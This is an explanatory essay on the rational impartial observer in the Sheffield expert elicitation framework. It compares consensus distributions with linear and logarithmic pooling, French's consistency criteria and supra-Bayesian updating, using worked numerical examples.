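# The Rational Impartial Observer in Expert Elicitation: Whose Probabilities Does a Consensus Distribution State?

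## What is the rational impartial observer, and why was it introduced?

The rational impartial observer (RIO) is a fictional person used in one method of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for expressing what experts know about an uncertain quantity as a probability distribution. Organisations use elicitation when they need numbers but have little hard data. For example, a food regulator may want to know how much a bacterium multiplies during transport, or a drug company how well a compound will work in its next trial. When several experts take part, they start with different answers and usually still differ after hours of discussion. In the method that uses RIO, they then try to agree on the distribution that this observer could reasonably hold after seeing their individual judgements and listening to their discussion. The experts need not hold that distribution themselves.

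The method is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a free package of documents, templates and software. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, explains why the method needs a fictional person, and his argument rests on a particular view of what a probability is.

### Probability as a degree of belief

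Many people learn probability as a frequency, the share of times something happens in a long run of repetitions. On that view, a fixed but unknown quantity has no probability distribution, because nothing about it repeats. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses food risks for the EU, and its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) warns that some experts will have been trained this way.

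The rival view, which O'Hagan traces back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Bets make this idea concrete. Suppose an expert names 2 as the median of some quantity, the value it is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. EFSA has the facilitator, who runs the session, offer a choice between a reward that pays out if the true value is below 2 and one that pays out if it is above. An expert who prefers one of them has named the wrong median and should move it. To test a stated chance of 1 in 20, the expert compares a bet on the event with a bet on drawing the single red ball from a bag of twenty. Experts pass these tests by being indifferent between the two bets, which doesn't require knowing the true value. Two experts can pass with different numbers without either being mistaken, because each number expresses that expert's own belief.

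Elicitation builds a distribution out of a few such judgements. An expert might give a median and two quartiles (together these cut the range into four equally likely parts), and software fits a standard curve to them. EFSA points out that experts construct their judgements when asked, rather than reading them off a distribution already in their heads. The questioning itself can influence those judgements. O'Hagan tested this on people attending his courses. He asked for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had declared themselves Muslim in the 2011 census, and for the probability that more than 2 million had. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million figure first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. He admits that this was not a proper random sample, but the pattern held in all ten courses apart from one inversion.

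### One distribution from several experts

A client who consults several experts usually wants a single probability distribution from them. A risk model takes one distribution for each uncertain input, and a Bayesian analysis needs one prior, the probabilities that somebody holds before new data come in. Somebody therefore has to combine the experts' judgements, which statisticians call aggregation. O'Hagan describes two main approaches to it.

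In mathematical aggregation, or pooling, each expert gives a separate distribution and a formula combines them. The formula can be a plain average or, as in Roger Cooke's method, an average with weights that depend on how well each expert does on seed variables, which are questions whose answers the facilitator knows and the experts do not. In behavioral aggregation, the experts talk and agree on one distribution themselves. The Delphi method uses elements of both. Experts see anonymous summaries of each other's answers over several rounds, and a formula then combines their final answers.

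Pooling requires a choice among many rules, and O'Hagan cites a 1985 result by Simon French that no fixed rule can meet two reasonable consistency conditions at once. Pooling also removes most of the opportunity for experts to learn from each other. Discussion provides that opportunity, but it has well-known social hazards. Junior people defer to senior ones, and forceful people win arguments they should lose. Groups also tend to become more certain than their information warrants because they are trying to agree. SHELF's developers still chose discussion because they believed it makes better use of what the experts know, and much of the protocol is meant to limit these hazards.

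### How a SHELF elicitation runs

Before the meeting, the client drafts an evidence dossier and the experts add whatever they think is missing. O'Hagan aims for four to eight experts who will listen. Someone with immovable opinions, however eminent, may do better to send a written submission. At the meeting, the facilitator trains the experts and takes them through a practice question. People rely on evidence that comes easily to mind, which tends to be recent or their own, so the facilitator also reviews the dossier with them to remind them of the rest.

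Next, each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then quartiles. The extremes come first because an expert who starts from a best guess tends to stay too close to it.

EFSA illustrates these steps with an invented case. A consignment of food carries 100 units of a bacterium per gram when it enters the EU, and four experts judge how contaminated it will be when it reaches its end user. They agree on a plausible range of 5 to 5,000, then privately give medians of 200, 350, 100 and 500. The facilitator shows them all the figures and a fitted curve for each expert, under anonymous labels, and they start by discussing where they differ. Expert 3, with a median of 100, thinks contamination is as likely to fall as to rise on the journey, while the other three expect it to rise. Expert 1 realises that most journeys lack the controlled conditions he or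 she had assumed, and now thinks his or her estimates were too low. Experts 2 and 4 hear from a specialist adviser and decide that their upper quartiles were too high.

Until the group round, the experts have spoken for themselves. The facilitator now asks them to speak for an impartial outsider, and in EFSA's example they settle on a median of 275 with quartiles of 100 and 950. That median is halfway between the two middle private medians, so a simple compromise would have given the same figure. The experts feel that the first curve the facilitator fits understates the risk of heavy contamination, so they raise their median to 330 and accept the second curve, which puts a 10% probability on contamination above 2,330.

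O'Hagan prefers to change the type of question for this last round. If experts have already given private medians and the facilitator then asks for the observer's median, they are likely to haggle over a figure somewhere between their own. He recommends that the facilitator instead pick three values and ask what probability the observer would give to the quantity being above or below each one. None of the three should invite the answer 0.5, which he considers too easy and lazy a judgement.

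The facilitator also challenges the answers on the observer's behalf. If the group's distribution shows less uncertainty than the spread of private opinions, and nothing said in the discussion explains why, the discussion may have made the group overconfident.

### "Whose probability distribution is this?"

For every method of aggregation, O'Hagan asks whose beliefs the aggregate distribution represents. Clients want the distribution to represent uncertainty, and they use it as a prior or as an input to a decision. The question is fair because, if probabilities are degrees of belief, a distribution used in these ways has to make sense as some person's beliefs.

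He thinks a pooled distribution plainly states nobody's probabilities. If one expert gives an event a probability of 10% and another gives it 90%, the average is 50%, which neither believes. Dallow, Best and Montague, statisticians at the drug company GSK, raise the same complaint from practice in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017). GSK used SHELF in over 30 studies during 2015 and 2016. They advise against averaging when experts strongly disagree, because the result can represent no one's beliefs, but they are relaxed about it when the experts' distributions largely overlap.

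O'Hagan doubts that even a group that has discussed the question has a belief of its own. Discussion may change the experts' opinions, but they will still hold different beliefs afterwards. If they accept a single distribution anyway, they have probably compromised, and the client learns the outcome of a negotiation. Pressing them harder to agree makes this worse, because a forced consensus does not reflect a real convergence of opinion.

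That leaves no actual person or group as the owner, so O'Hagan supplies a fictional one. The distribution is, "at least notionally, RIO's distribution". He then makes the bolder claim that this is in effect what people want whenever they consult several experts. On this view, a client who convenes a panel wants to know what a sensible outsider would think after hearing all the experts. If that is right, the client was asking for the observer's view from the start, and the observer would be a useful concept even if experts were better at agreeing.

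Models often need two uncertain quantities, and somebody has to decide whether they are independent. Attributing the distribution to a person, even a fictional one, helps with this decision. On the subjective view, the quantities are independent if learning about one would not change a person's beliefs about the other. A SHELF facilitator can ask the experts whether the observer's beliefs would change. O'Hagan notes that a pooled distribution does not represent any person's beliefs, so the facilitator or the client has to impose an assumption about independence.

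The most contestable step is the first one. A supporter of Cooke's method can reply that a distribution should be judged by its track record, whoever holds it. O'Hagan himself cites supporting evidence from Cooke and colleagues, whose analyses found that performance weights beat equal weights, although these tested predictions of seed variables and not of the quantities that clients cared about. In 2014 EFSA found no published evidence of the Sheffield method's performance, partly because the method uses no seed questions. In 2019 O'Hagan thought that nobody could say which of the leading protocols was the most accurate. His argument therefore gives the observer's distribution a meaning but does not establish how accurate it is.

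One could also invent a fictional owner for the average of the experts' distributions, a person who trusts every expert equally, and nothing in the argument rules this out. The difference between the average and the consensus distribution has to come from the word "reasonably", because the experts must judge whether the evidence and arguments in front of them would justify a belief, which calculating an average does not require.

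### What the observer has seen and what the experts hear

O'Hagan defines the observer as someone who has seen the experts' individual judgements and listened to their discussion. The facilitator tells the experts that the observer would not agree completely with any one of them, but would see merit in all of their opinions and give some more weight, because some arguments will have been more persuasive than others. The experts decide how much more weight to give, on the ground that those who took part in the argument are best able to judge its strength. EFSA calls this one of the method's principal tenets, and suggests that the facilitator tell the experts it is better for them to make this judgement than for EFSA to do so.

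EFSA considers it unnecessary, and usually unrealistic, to expect all the experts to hold the same beliefs after the discussion. Dallow and colleagues write that the process should not require anyone to adopt the consensus as a personal belief. When the final distribution is far from one expert's private judgement, EFSA has the facilitator raise the difference with that expert, who may answer either that they have changed their mind or that they accept that an impartial observer would also give weight to the other experts' judgements.

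This permission to disagree is a large part of the device's appeal, since experts can accept the distribution without giving up their own views. O'Hagan reports that in his experience groups taking the observer's perspective have never failed to agree. GSK's statisticians have seen groups fail to agree, and EFSA provides for this by having the facilitator elicit a separate distribution from each faction.

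The briefing's requirement that the observer find merit in every expert's view is questionable, because neither rationality nor impartiality implies it. A rational listener who hears one expert refute another's reasoning might well side entirely with the first. By ruling this out in advance, the briefing favors distributions somewhere among the experts' own. That preference is sensible when the experts are well chosen and share most of their evidence, but it is an extra assumption about the panel that isn't apparent from the term "rational impartial observer".

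### When the phrase appeared, and its variants

The idea of the rational impartial observer (RIO) is older than its name. EFSA's 2014 guidance builds on SHELF version 2.0, released in September 2010, and both O'Hagan and Oakley sat on its working group. Its instructions for the group round contain the whole idea, but they call the fictional person "an intelligent and impartial observer". The word "rational" appears only in a nearby footnote, misprinted as "rationale", where it describes the consensus. By 2017, Dallow and colleagues were using the initials RIO and presenting the observer as a standard part of SHELF. The name most likely settled between 2014 and 2017. Version 3.0, released in October 2016, is the natural candidate for introducing it, but O'Hagan's release notes in *SHELF*, the framework's web page, do not mention the observer for any version from 1.0 (2008) to 4 (June 2019).

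The completed form in EFSA's 2014 guidance uses yet another figure, "an impartial expert". The full name, rational impartial observer, appears in two later EFSA opinions on treating animal by-products, *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards* (2021) and *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7* (2023). In the current SHELF software, the main protocol ends with a single set of "RIO" judgements, and pooling is in a separate app.

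| Source | The fictional person | What this person has taken in | What the experts state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2014, instructions | "an intelligent and impartial observer" | the experts' different opinions and arguments | what the observer "might now reasonably believe" |
| EFSA, 2014, completed form | "an impartial expert" | the range of opinions expressed | a "reasonable judgement" |
| Dallow and colleagues, 2017 | "Rational Independent Observer" | the preceding conversations | what the observer "would determine" |
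| O'Hagan, 2019 | "rational impartial observer" | individual judgements and discussion | what the observer "might reasonably believe" |
| *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, 2023 | "rational impartial observer" | evidence, uncertainties, individual judgements and discussion | what the observer "would judge" |

Some of these differences matter. An impartial expert could bring their own knowledge, whereas an observer has only what the panel supplied. The completed 2014 form also mentions opinions but not arguments, which encourages the experts to look for the middle of a range. EFSA later ruled this out by telling the experts that the consensus is neither an average of their judgements nor a compromise in which some of them defer to others. Its later wording also explicitly gives the observer the evidence and its uncertainties to consider.

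GSK's word "independent" shifts the emphasis from the observer's fairness to the observer's ties to the project. The two are different, since a person with a stake in a drug can still be fair about it and an outsider can be prejudiced. Dallow and colleagues do not explain their choice of word, but over-optimism is one of their main worries, and many of their experts belong to the project team or have some other interest in seeing the trial go ahead. It is natural for such a group to imagine an observer from outside the project.

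The verbs in the last column also differ. O'Hagan asks what the observer *might* reasonably believe, which allows several acceptable distributions. GSK and the later EFSA panels ask what the observer *would* determine or judge, as though a rational and impartial person who had heard the discussion could reach only one conclusion.

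## How does the observer's distribution differ from a pooled average?

A pooled average depends only on the experts' stated probabilities and the weights assigned to the experts. The rational impartial observer's distribution also takes into account the reasons the experts gave. Often those reasons make little difference, but in some simple cases they change the probability from 50% to 90%, or from 9% to about 80%.

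### The linear and logarithmic pools

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. For an event A and n experts, the formula is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Here P₁(A) is the first expert's probability for A, and w₁ is that expert's weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. They can be equal or reflect the experts' scores on seed variables.

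The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, so it multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define it for each possible outcome ω:

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × P₂(ω)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

The constant c rescales the results so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, converting each probability to odds and taking their geometric mean gives the same answer.

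Linear and logarithmic pools can differ a lot. If one expert gives an event 1% and another gives it 50%, the linear pool with equal weights is 25.5% and the logarithmic pool with the same weights is about 9%. If any expert gives an outcome a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, whatever the others think, so Dietrich and List allow only experts who rule nothing out.

For uncertain quantities, "average" can mean averaging the experts' probabilities, as it does in this section, or averaging their medians and quartiles. Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, gives an example with two experts. The first spreads their probability evenly between 0 and 5, and the second spreads it evenly between 5 and 15. Averaging their probabilities gives a median of 5 and quartiles of 2.5 and 10. Averaging their medians and quartiles gives a much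 narrower distribution, with a median of 6.25 and quartiles of about 4.4 and 8.1. Hartley reports that this second method usually does worse in large comparisons but remains common because it is so easy.

### French's two criteria

According to Simon French's 1985 survey, no fixed pooling rule can satisfy a certain pair of consistency criteria at once. O'Hagan does not name the two criteria, but they are almost certainly marginalization and external Bayesianity. French lists both among the desirable properties of a pool in *Expert Judgement*, a later set of lecture slides.

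Marginalization requires that the pooled probability of an event not depend on how finely the facilitator divides the other possibilities. Suppose two experts both give heavy contamination of a food a 50% probability. The first gives moderate contamination 40% and light contamination 10%, and the second does the reverse. If the facilitator asks only whether contamination will be heavy, the linear and logarithmic pools both give 50%. If the facilitator asks about all three levels, the linear pool still gives 50%, but the logarithmic pool starts from geometric averages of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. These sum to 0.9, and rescaling them raises heavy contamination to 56%, although both experts said 50%. McConway proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools satisfy marginalization.

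External Bayesianity requires that, when all the experts interpret new evidence in the same way, the result is the same whether they each update their probabilities before pooling or somebody updates the pooled probability afterwards. By Bayes' theorem, a person updates by multiplying their odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

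If two equally weighted experts give probabilities of 10% and 90%, their average is 50%, and new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the experts update first, they move to 50% and about 99%, which average only 74%. The linear pool therefore fails the test, because its result depends on the order. The logarithmic pool gives 90% in either order, and Genest proved that, under certain regularity conditions, it is the only formula whose result doesn't depend on the order. Dietrich and List point out that when the order matters, a person who controls the release of evidence can influence the result by choosing when to release it.

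If only linear pools pass the first test and only logarithmic pools pass the second, the only rule that passes both is one that uses a single expert's distribution and ignores the rest. In another paper, Genest reached the same conclusion from two "intuitively appealing" axioms.

French's result does not apply to SHELF, because a SHELF group follows no fixed formula, but SHELF groups can still be inconsistent. A group might well give heavy contamination a different probability when the form has three levels instead of two, and nobody would notice because the group normally answers only once. An observer could also have a good reason to fail the first test, because an expert's views on moderate and light contamination may reveal something about how that expert reasons.

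### When two experts both say 50%

Suppose two experts each give a claim a prior probability of 10%, and each then obtains evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Their odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so each now states a probability of 50%. The linear and logarithmic pools of their judgements are both 50%, whatever the weights.

The observer's probability should depend on where the experts' evidence came from. If the two experts read the same study, there is only one piece of evidence, and 50% is right. If they ran separate experiments with independent errors, the observer should start from odds of 1 to 9 and multiply by 9 twice, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. The discussion could also reveal a case between these two, or show that the evidence was worthless.

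| What the discussion reveals | Combined likelihood ratio | Observer's probability | Either pool of the private judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts have independent evidence | 9 × 9 = 81 | 90% | 50% |
| Each has two items with a ratio of 3, and one item is common to both | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 75% | 50% |
| They have the same evidence | 9 | 50% | 50% |
| They have the same evidence, and it is worthless | 1 | 10% | 50% |

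The experts' private probabilities are identical in all four rows, so any formula that uses only those probabilities gives the same result for each row. Dietrich and List make a similar point about a panel of climate experts who each reach 0.9 from their own private evidence. The panel knows more than any member, so its probability should be higher than 0.9.

For such cases they recommend multiplying the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them, with a correction for what the experts believed at the start. In the example above, multiplying the two experts' odds and dividing by the prior odds correctly gives 9 to 1. A formula can therefore reach 90% too, but somebody has to supply the prior and establish that the experts' evidence does not overlap. If both experts had read the same study, the formula would still give 90%, when the right answer is 50%. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling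 under asymmetric information*, offers a more complex solution that handles any pattern of overlap, but using it requires knowing the pattern.

A stated probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) imagine that Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses, 3 of them heads. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3, so any average of the two is also 0.3. If they watched different tosses, their combined evidence is 33 heads in 110 tosses. Suppose the next ten tosses all come up heads. Judging by the proportion of heads, someone with Beatrice's evidence should then raise the probability to 0.65, while someone with the combined evidence should raise it only to about 0.36. Babic and colleagues conclude that a group should combine its evidence first and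 derive its probabilities from that.

These examples are a stronger argument for discussion than for the observer. If the two experts at 50% explain their evidence to each other and find that it is independent, each should move to 90%, and a pool of their revised probabilities will also be 90%. Some protocols, such as IDEA, work this way. Experts make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and revise them privately, and a formula then combines the revised estimates. An observer adds something to such a protocol only if the experts revise too little, or if they still disagree after the discussion for reasons that justify something other than an average.

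The 90% case is also less common in SHELF than it might seem, because the experts all read the evidence dossier before they make their private judgements and so already share most of the written evidence. Dietrich and List think a group should adopt a probability that all its members reach from exactly the same information. The remaining independent evidence is mostly what an expert knows from experience or left out of the dossier.

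### Does "merit in every expert" pull the group towards the middle?

O'Hagan's briefing about merit and weight fails when a group applies it to the two experts who each start at 50% with independent evidence, because every way of weighting their opinions gives 50%. To reach 90%, the group has to go well beyond what any member initially believed, and instructions about weighting opinions give it no reason to do that.

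"Merit" can apply to an expert's evidence or to an expert's number. An observer who finds merit in both experts' evidence counts both pieces and arrives at 90%, while one who finds merit in both numbers stays at 50%, the average. The briefing does not rule out 90%, because it also states that the observer would not agree completely with any one expert. But an expert who hears that some opinions deserve more weight than others will most naturally think of a weighted average.

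The facilitator's other reminders also encourage caution. O'Hagan advises facilitators to remember that an argument does not become twice as valid because two people make it. This protects the group against counting the same evidence twice, as if the experts in the third row of the table belonged in the first. His checklist has no matching reminder that two people with different arguments may together justify more confidence than either has alone. The facilitator also challenges a distribution that is narrower than the private opinions. This caution is understandable because overconfidence is probably the more common failing in groups, but it makes a group less likely to move outside the range of its members' opinions when the evidence calls for it.

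A facilitator could reduce this problem by asking, before the group round, what evidence each expert used that the others did not have. SHELF facilitators already ask experts to explain their judgements by referring to the dossier, so this question would add little time to the meeting.

### Laura, Ray and the interest rate

Agreement between experts can also mislead. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, describes a two-member central bank committee considering a rise in interest rates. The members want to know whether the harm from the rise will be limited in both the labour market and the real estate sector. Laura specialises in the labour market and Ray in real estate.

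| Probability that the harm will be limited in | Laura | Ray | Linear pool, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| the labour market | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| real estate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The linear pool gives a probability of 0.09 that both sectors will escape, whatever the weights, because Laura and Ray both assign it 0.09. Hill calls this agreement spurious. Laura doubts that both sectors will escape because she is pessimistic about real estate, and Ray because he is pessimistic about the labour market. Each is pessimistic only about the sector outside their own field, which is the one the other expert is confident about.

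Somebody who trusts each specialist in their own sector gives the labour market a 0.9 probability of escaping serious harm, and real estate the same. If the sectors are independent, the probability that both escape is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Even if they aren't, it must be between 0.8 and 0.9, because each sector has a 10% chance of serious harm and so the chance that at least one suffers it is between 10% and 20%. A probability in that range could easily change the committee's decision.

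Switching to the logarithmic pool doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the joint event a probability of at most 0.25, which it reaches with equal weights. Each pool gives an expert a single weight for everything, so raising Laura's influence on the labour market also raises it on real estate, where she knows less. The weights in a linear pool could vary by event, but Dietrich and List point out that the results may then no longer be probabilities. In this case, following Laura on labour and Ray on real estate gives 0.9 for each sector, while averaging their views of the joint event still gives 0.09, and no coherent set of probabilities can include all three numbers.

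An observer who listened to Laura and Ray would know which sector each specialised in. Even a cautious observer, who gave the non-specialist's view a quarter of the weight in each sector, would put the probability for each sector at 0.7. If the sectors are independent, the joint probability would then be 0.49, more than five times the figure on which both experts agreed.

However, a SHELF group gets this benefit only if the facilitator asks about the two sectors separately. If the facilitator asks only whether both will escape, Laura and Ray each privately write down 0.09. SHELF discussions start with the points on which the experts differ, and here there would seem to be none, so the group might adopt 0.09 for the observer within minutes. O'Hagan recommends a technique called elaboration, which would reveal the disagreement in this example by replacing a complicated quantity with simpler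 ones that the experts can judge separately.

Hill's solution is a new family of formulas in which the weight on an expert's judgement can vary with the issue. As with independent evidence, a formula can account for differences in expertise if it is given the right information, here how much each expert knows about each sector. A discussion is one way to find that out.

### Who decides whether two quantities are independent?

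In SHELF, the experts decide on the observer's behalf whether two quantities are independent, whereas with a pool the facilitator or the client decides. That decision can matter even when all the experts agree that the quantities are independent.

Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 0.9, another gives each 0.1, and both consider the events independent. The client could average the probabilities for each event, getting 0.5 for each, and multiply these averages to get 0.25 for both events happening. Or the client could average the experts' joint probabilities, 0.81 and 0.01, to get 0.41. Both calculations use a linear pool, and the formula does not determine which is right.

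French gives a reason to prefer something like the second calculation. When the first event happens, an outsider learns that the expert who gave it a probability of 0.9 is probably the better judge, and should therefore give more weight to that expert's view of the second event. In this calculation, learning that the first event has happened raises the probability of the second from 0.5 to 0.82. Two events can therefore be independent for every expert on the panel but dependent for an outsider who is unsure which expert to trust.

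The observer is this kind of outsider, so SHELF's question is harder than it sounds. In 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop for a UK Department of Health project looking ahead to 2035. Five experts judged how the rate of long-term health conditions would change among people over 85, people aged 40 to 65 and people under 18. They thought it reasonable for the observer to treat the three changes as independent because the age groups were so far apart. That is a good reason for an expert to treat them as independent, but the observer also has to consider whether someone who was too pessimistic about the over-85s was probably too pessimistic about the middle-aged as well. If so, learning the true figure for one group would change the observer's beliefs about the other.

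### What a formula does better

Pooling has practical advantages over making a judgement on behalf of the observer. Anybody with the experts' probabilities and weights can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Hartley points out that researchers can therefore test pooling formulas on old data and reuse earlier elicitations, whereas repeating a group discussion means running a new elicitation. The calculation is also unaffected by deference to senior experts or a wish to finish early, both of which can influence a group. Good facilitation reduces these pressures, but Hartley doubts that it can remove them completely.

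The linear pool also prevents one kind of manipulation. Its probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, so nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding a question about hail. Dietrich and List accept that this kind of pooling can be a fair way to represent a panel's opinions, but they do not think it makes the best use of the panel's information. A client who mainly wants a fair summary of the experts' opinions may reasonably choose the linear pool.

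The average is harder to interpret as somebody's belief. The previous section suggested treating it as the belief of an imagined person who trusts every expert equally. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, shows that this person cannot trust them completely. For example, someone might plan to adopt either of two weather forecasters' probabilities on learning it alone, and to take a weighted average on learning that the two differ. Those plans conflict with the laws of probability unless the person is certain that the forecasters will agree. This limit on trust may not matter to clients who care only about accuracy, since a formula can predict well without describing anybody's beliefs.

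Without a formula, a group's result can be hard to justify from the record, as the health workshop shows. The experts agreed that the observer would give a 20% probability to a rise of more than 4% in the rate of long-term conditions among the over-85s. In their private judgements, only one of the five had given this less than 25%. An equal-weight average would have been above 20% unless four experts had said exactly 25% and the fifth had said zero, so the group almost certainly settled below the average. O'Hagan writes that he questioned the figure at the time and that the experts had reasons for keeping it, but the official record contains neither his challenge nor their reasons. He accepts that a reader of the record "will rightly wonder whether the final judgments are fully defensible".

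## How does it differ from the decision-maker's own posterior?

A decision-maker who consults a panel resembles the rational impartial observer, since both are outsiders who learn what the experts think. But she is a real person who had some view of the question before she asked anyone, may have evidence the panel never saw, and may trust some experts more than others. All of this should affect her posterior, the probability she holds after hearing from the panel, whereas the observer's distribution includes none of it.

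### The supra-Bayesian model

A supra-Bayesian is a decision-maker who treats the experts' stated probabilities as data and updates her own prior on them by Bayes' theorem. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, traces the label to a 1976 book by Keeney and Raiffa. For a claim A, and experts who state the probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the rule is

P(A | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ P(A) × P(q₁, …, qₙ | A)

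P(A) is her prior. The other factor is the probability that these experts would say what they said if A were true. She works out the same product for A being false, then rescales the two products so that they sum to one.

Every probability in this formula is the decision-maker's. She treats an expert's 70% as an observation, and its effect depends on how likely she thinks he is to say 70% if the event will happen and if it won't. Suppose she gives a 20% prior to a river flooding a town in the next ten years, and an expert says 70%. From his record on similar questions, she thinks he would say this with probability 0.3 if the flood is coming and 0.1 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If he were an alarmist who said 70% equally often in both cases, she would stay at 20%.

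A second forecast of 70%, from an expert with the same record, raises the decision-maker's probability to 69% if the two experts' errors are independent and leaves it at 43% if the second expert copied the first. In an intermediate case, she might think that, once the first expert has said 70%, the second will say it too with probability 0.6 if the flood is coming and 0.4 if it isn't. The second expert's answer then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises her probability to 53%.

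### What the decision-maker must supply

For an uncertain quantity, such as the height of a flood, statisticians usually simplify the task by assuming that the experts' errors follow a distribution with a standard shape. The decision-maker must still judge how much each expert tends to overestimate or underestimate, how large that expert's errors are, and how strongly each pair of experts' errors correlate, which makes 14 numbers for four experts.

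If n experts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, four experts count as 1.6 and ten as 1.8, and no panel counts as more than two. The decision-maker's own prior may also share errors with the experts' answers, for example if she has read the same reviews. Hartley credits French with pointing this out in 1980 and finds little research since on how to deal with it.

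These numbers would naturally come from seed variables. In the conference slides *Expert judgment*, French warns that without such data a decision-maker cannot assess how good the experts' judgements are, and that the experts' own confidence does not determine how uncertain she should be. Hartley built a supra-Bayesian model that uses seed variables to group similar experts and correct for their past errors. When he tested it on more than twenty earlier studies, its ranges matched the true values better than those from Cooke's performance weights, but they were wider and so less informative. Much of the extra width came from correcting for the experts' overconfidence.

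SHELF has no seed variables, and the experts judge one another on the observer's behalf. Hartley describes a 2011 study by Burgman and colleagues that gives some reason to doubt that experts do this well. About 110 life scientists rated how well they and their peers would do on technical questions. Self-ratings and peer ratings had a correlation of 0.85, but neither predicted who would be accurate. But the scientists were rating people, whereas a SHELF group is supposed to weigh arguments it has just heard. In the same study, the scientists became more accurate when they discussed their answers and then answered again.

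Few organisations have tried to work out the decision-maker's posterior. Hartley and French (2018), in *Elicitation and Calibration*, found that none of the published procedures for running an expert study built a full Bayesian model to produce it. Such models were too hard to implement until better computing recently made them practical.

### French's three settings

Whether there is a decision-maker to do this depends on the purpose of the elicitation. French distinguishes three settings, which Hartley describes in detail.

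In the *expert problem*, one decision-maker with a defined decision consults a group of experts and takes sole responsibility for the result. The supra-Bayesian model suits this setting because a particular person's prior and opinion of the experts should count. Using the observer's distribution can save her the work of modelling the experts, but she then has to add her own knowledge.

In the *group decision problem*, the experts are themselves the decision-makers. Hartley thinks it would be inappropriate for them to correct one another's probabilities for past errors. They might each use a different model, they would be biased about their own performance, and the result would look undemocratic. Using an observer avoids some of these problems, but people who must live with a decision have a reason to act on their own beliefs, and a fictional outsider's may not persuade them. The decision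 conference, which Lawrence Phillips did much to develop, suits this problem better. A facilitator helps the group build a shared model of its problem so that its members understand the issues and commit to a course of action.

In the *textbook problem*, experts state probabilities before anyone knows who will use them or for what decision. There is no decision-maker whose prior could go into the formula, so a fictional reader is a natural substitute. Hartley claims that textbook problems cannot have a behavioral solution, because behavioral methods require experts to discuss and agree on the issues. This seems too strong, since a panel can discuss how fast a bacterium grows without knowing which regulation will depend on the answer. His point is more convincing when an analyst combines judgements that experts published separately years ago, because there is no group to discuss them.

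EFSA works mostly on expert problems and occasionally on textbook ones. Hartley writes that EFSA's distributions seem to "represent the views of a rational scientist", which is close to the idea of a rational impartial observer. This fits an agency whose opinions go to many governments and companies, most of which have little evidence of their own.

The observer is therefore most useful in the textbook problem, but that is also where a distribution is hardest to adjust. Someone who reads the report ten years later has only the document and, unlike a client who sat in on the meeting, can't ask the experts what they took into account.

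### Correcting the observer's 10%

Suppose a panel agrees that the observer would give a claim a 10% probability. The decision-maker accepts this, but she also has a confidential test result that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. She multiplies the observer's odds of 1:9 by 4 and gets 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

She can do this without knowing how the panel reached 10%, but she needs to know that the panel had not seen her result. Otherwise the 10% already reflects it and she would be counting it twice. The test also must not share errors with the panel's evidence. A drug company makes the same kind of update when it uses an elicited distribution as a prior and updates it with trial results.

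A difference in starting points is harder to correct for. Suppose the observer began at 50% and the panel's evidence brought the figure down to 10%. The odds fell from 1:1 to 1:9, so the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A reader whose own prior was 20%, or odds of 1:4, should apply the same ratio, which gives odds of 1:36, or about 2.7%.

She can do this only if she knows that the observer began at 50%, and SHELF has no step in which the group states the observer's prior. The published 10% is compatible with very different bodies of evidence:

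| Observer's unstated prior | Likelihood ratio of the panel's evidence | Posterior for a reader whose prior is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/9 | 2.7% |
| 20% | 4/9 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | 20% |
| 2% | 49/9, or about 5.4 | 58% |

The same holds for a full distribution. At each possible value of the quantity, the reader would divide the observer's density by the observer's prior density, multiply by her own prior density, and rescale, so she needs to know the observer's prior.

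This matters only if the reader's prior is worth keeping. If her 20% was a guess and the panel knew everything she knew and more, she should drop it and take the observer's figure. She needs the likelihood ratio if her prior rests on information the panel lacked, or if she has good reason to start from a different prior than the observer's. Whether she can have such a reason depends on whether rational observers may differ in their priors.

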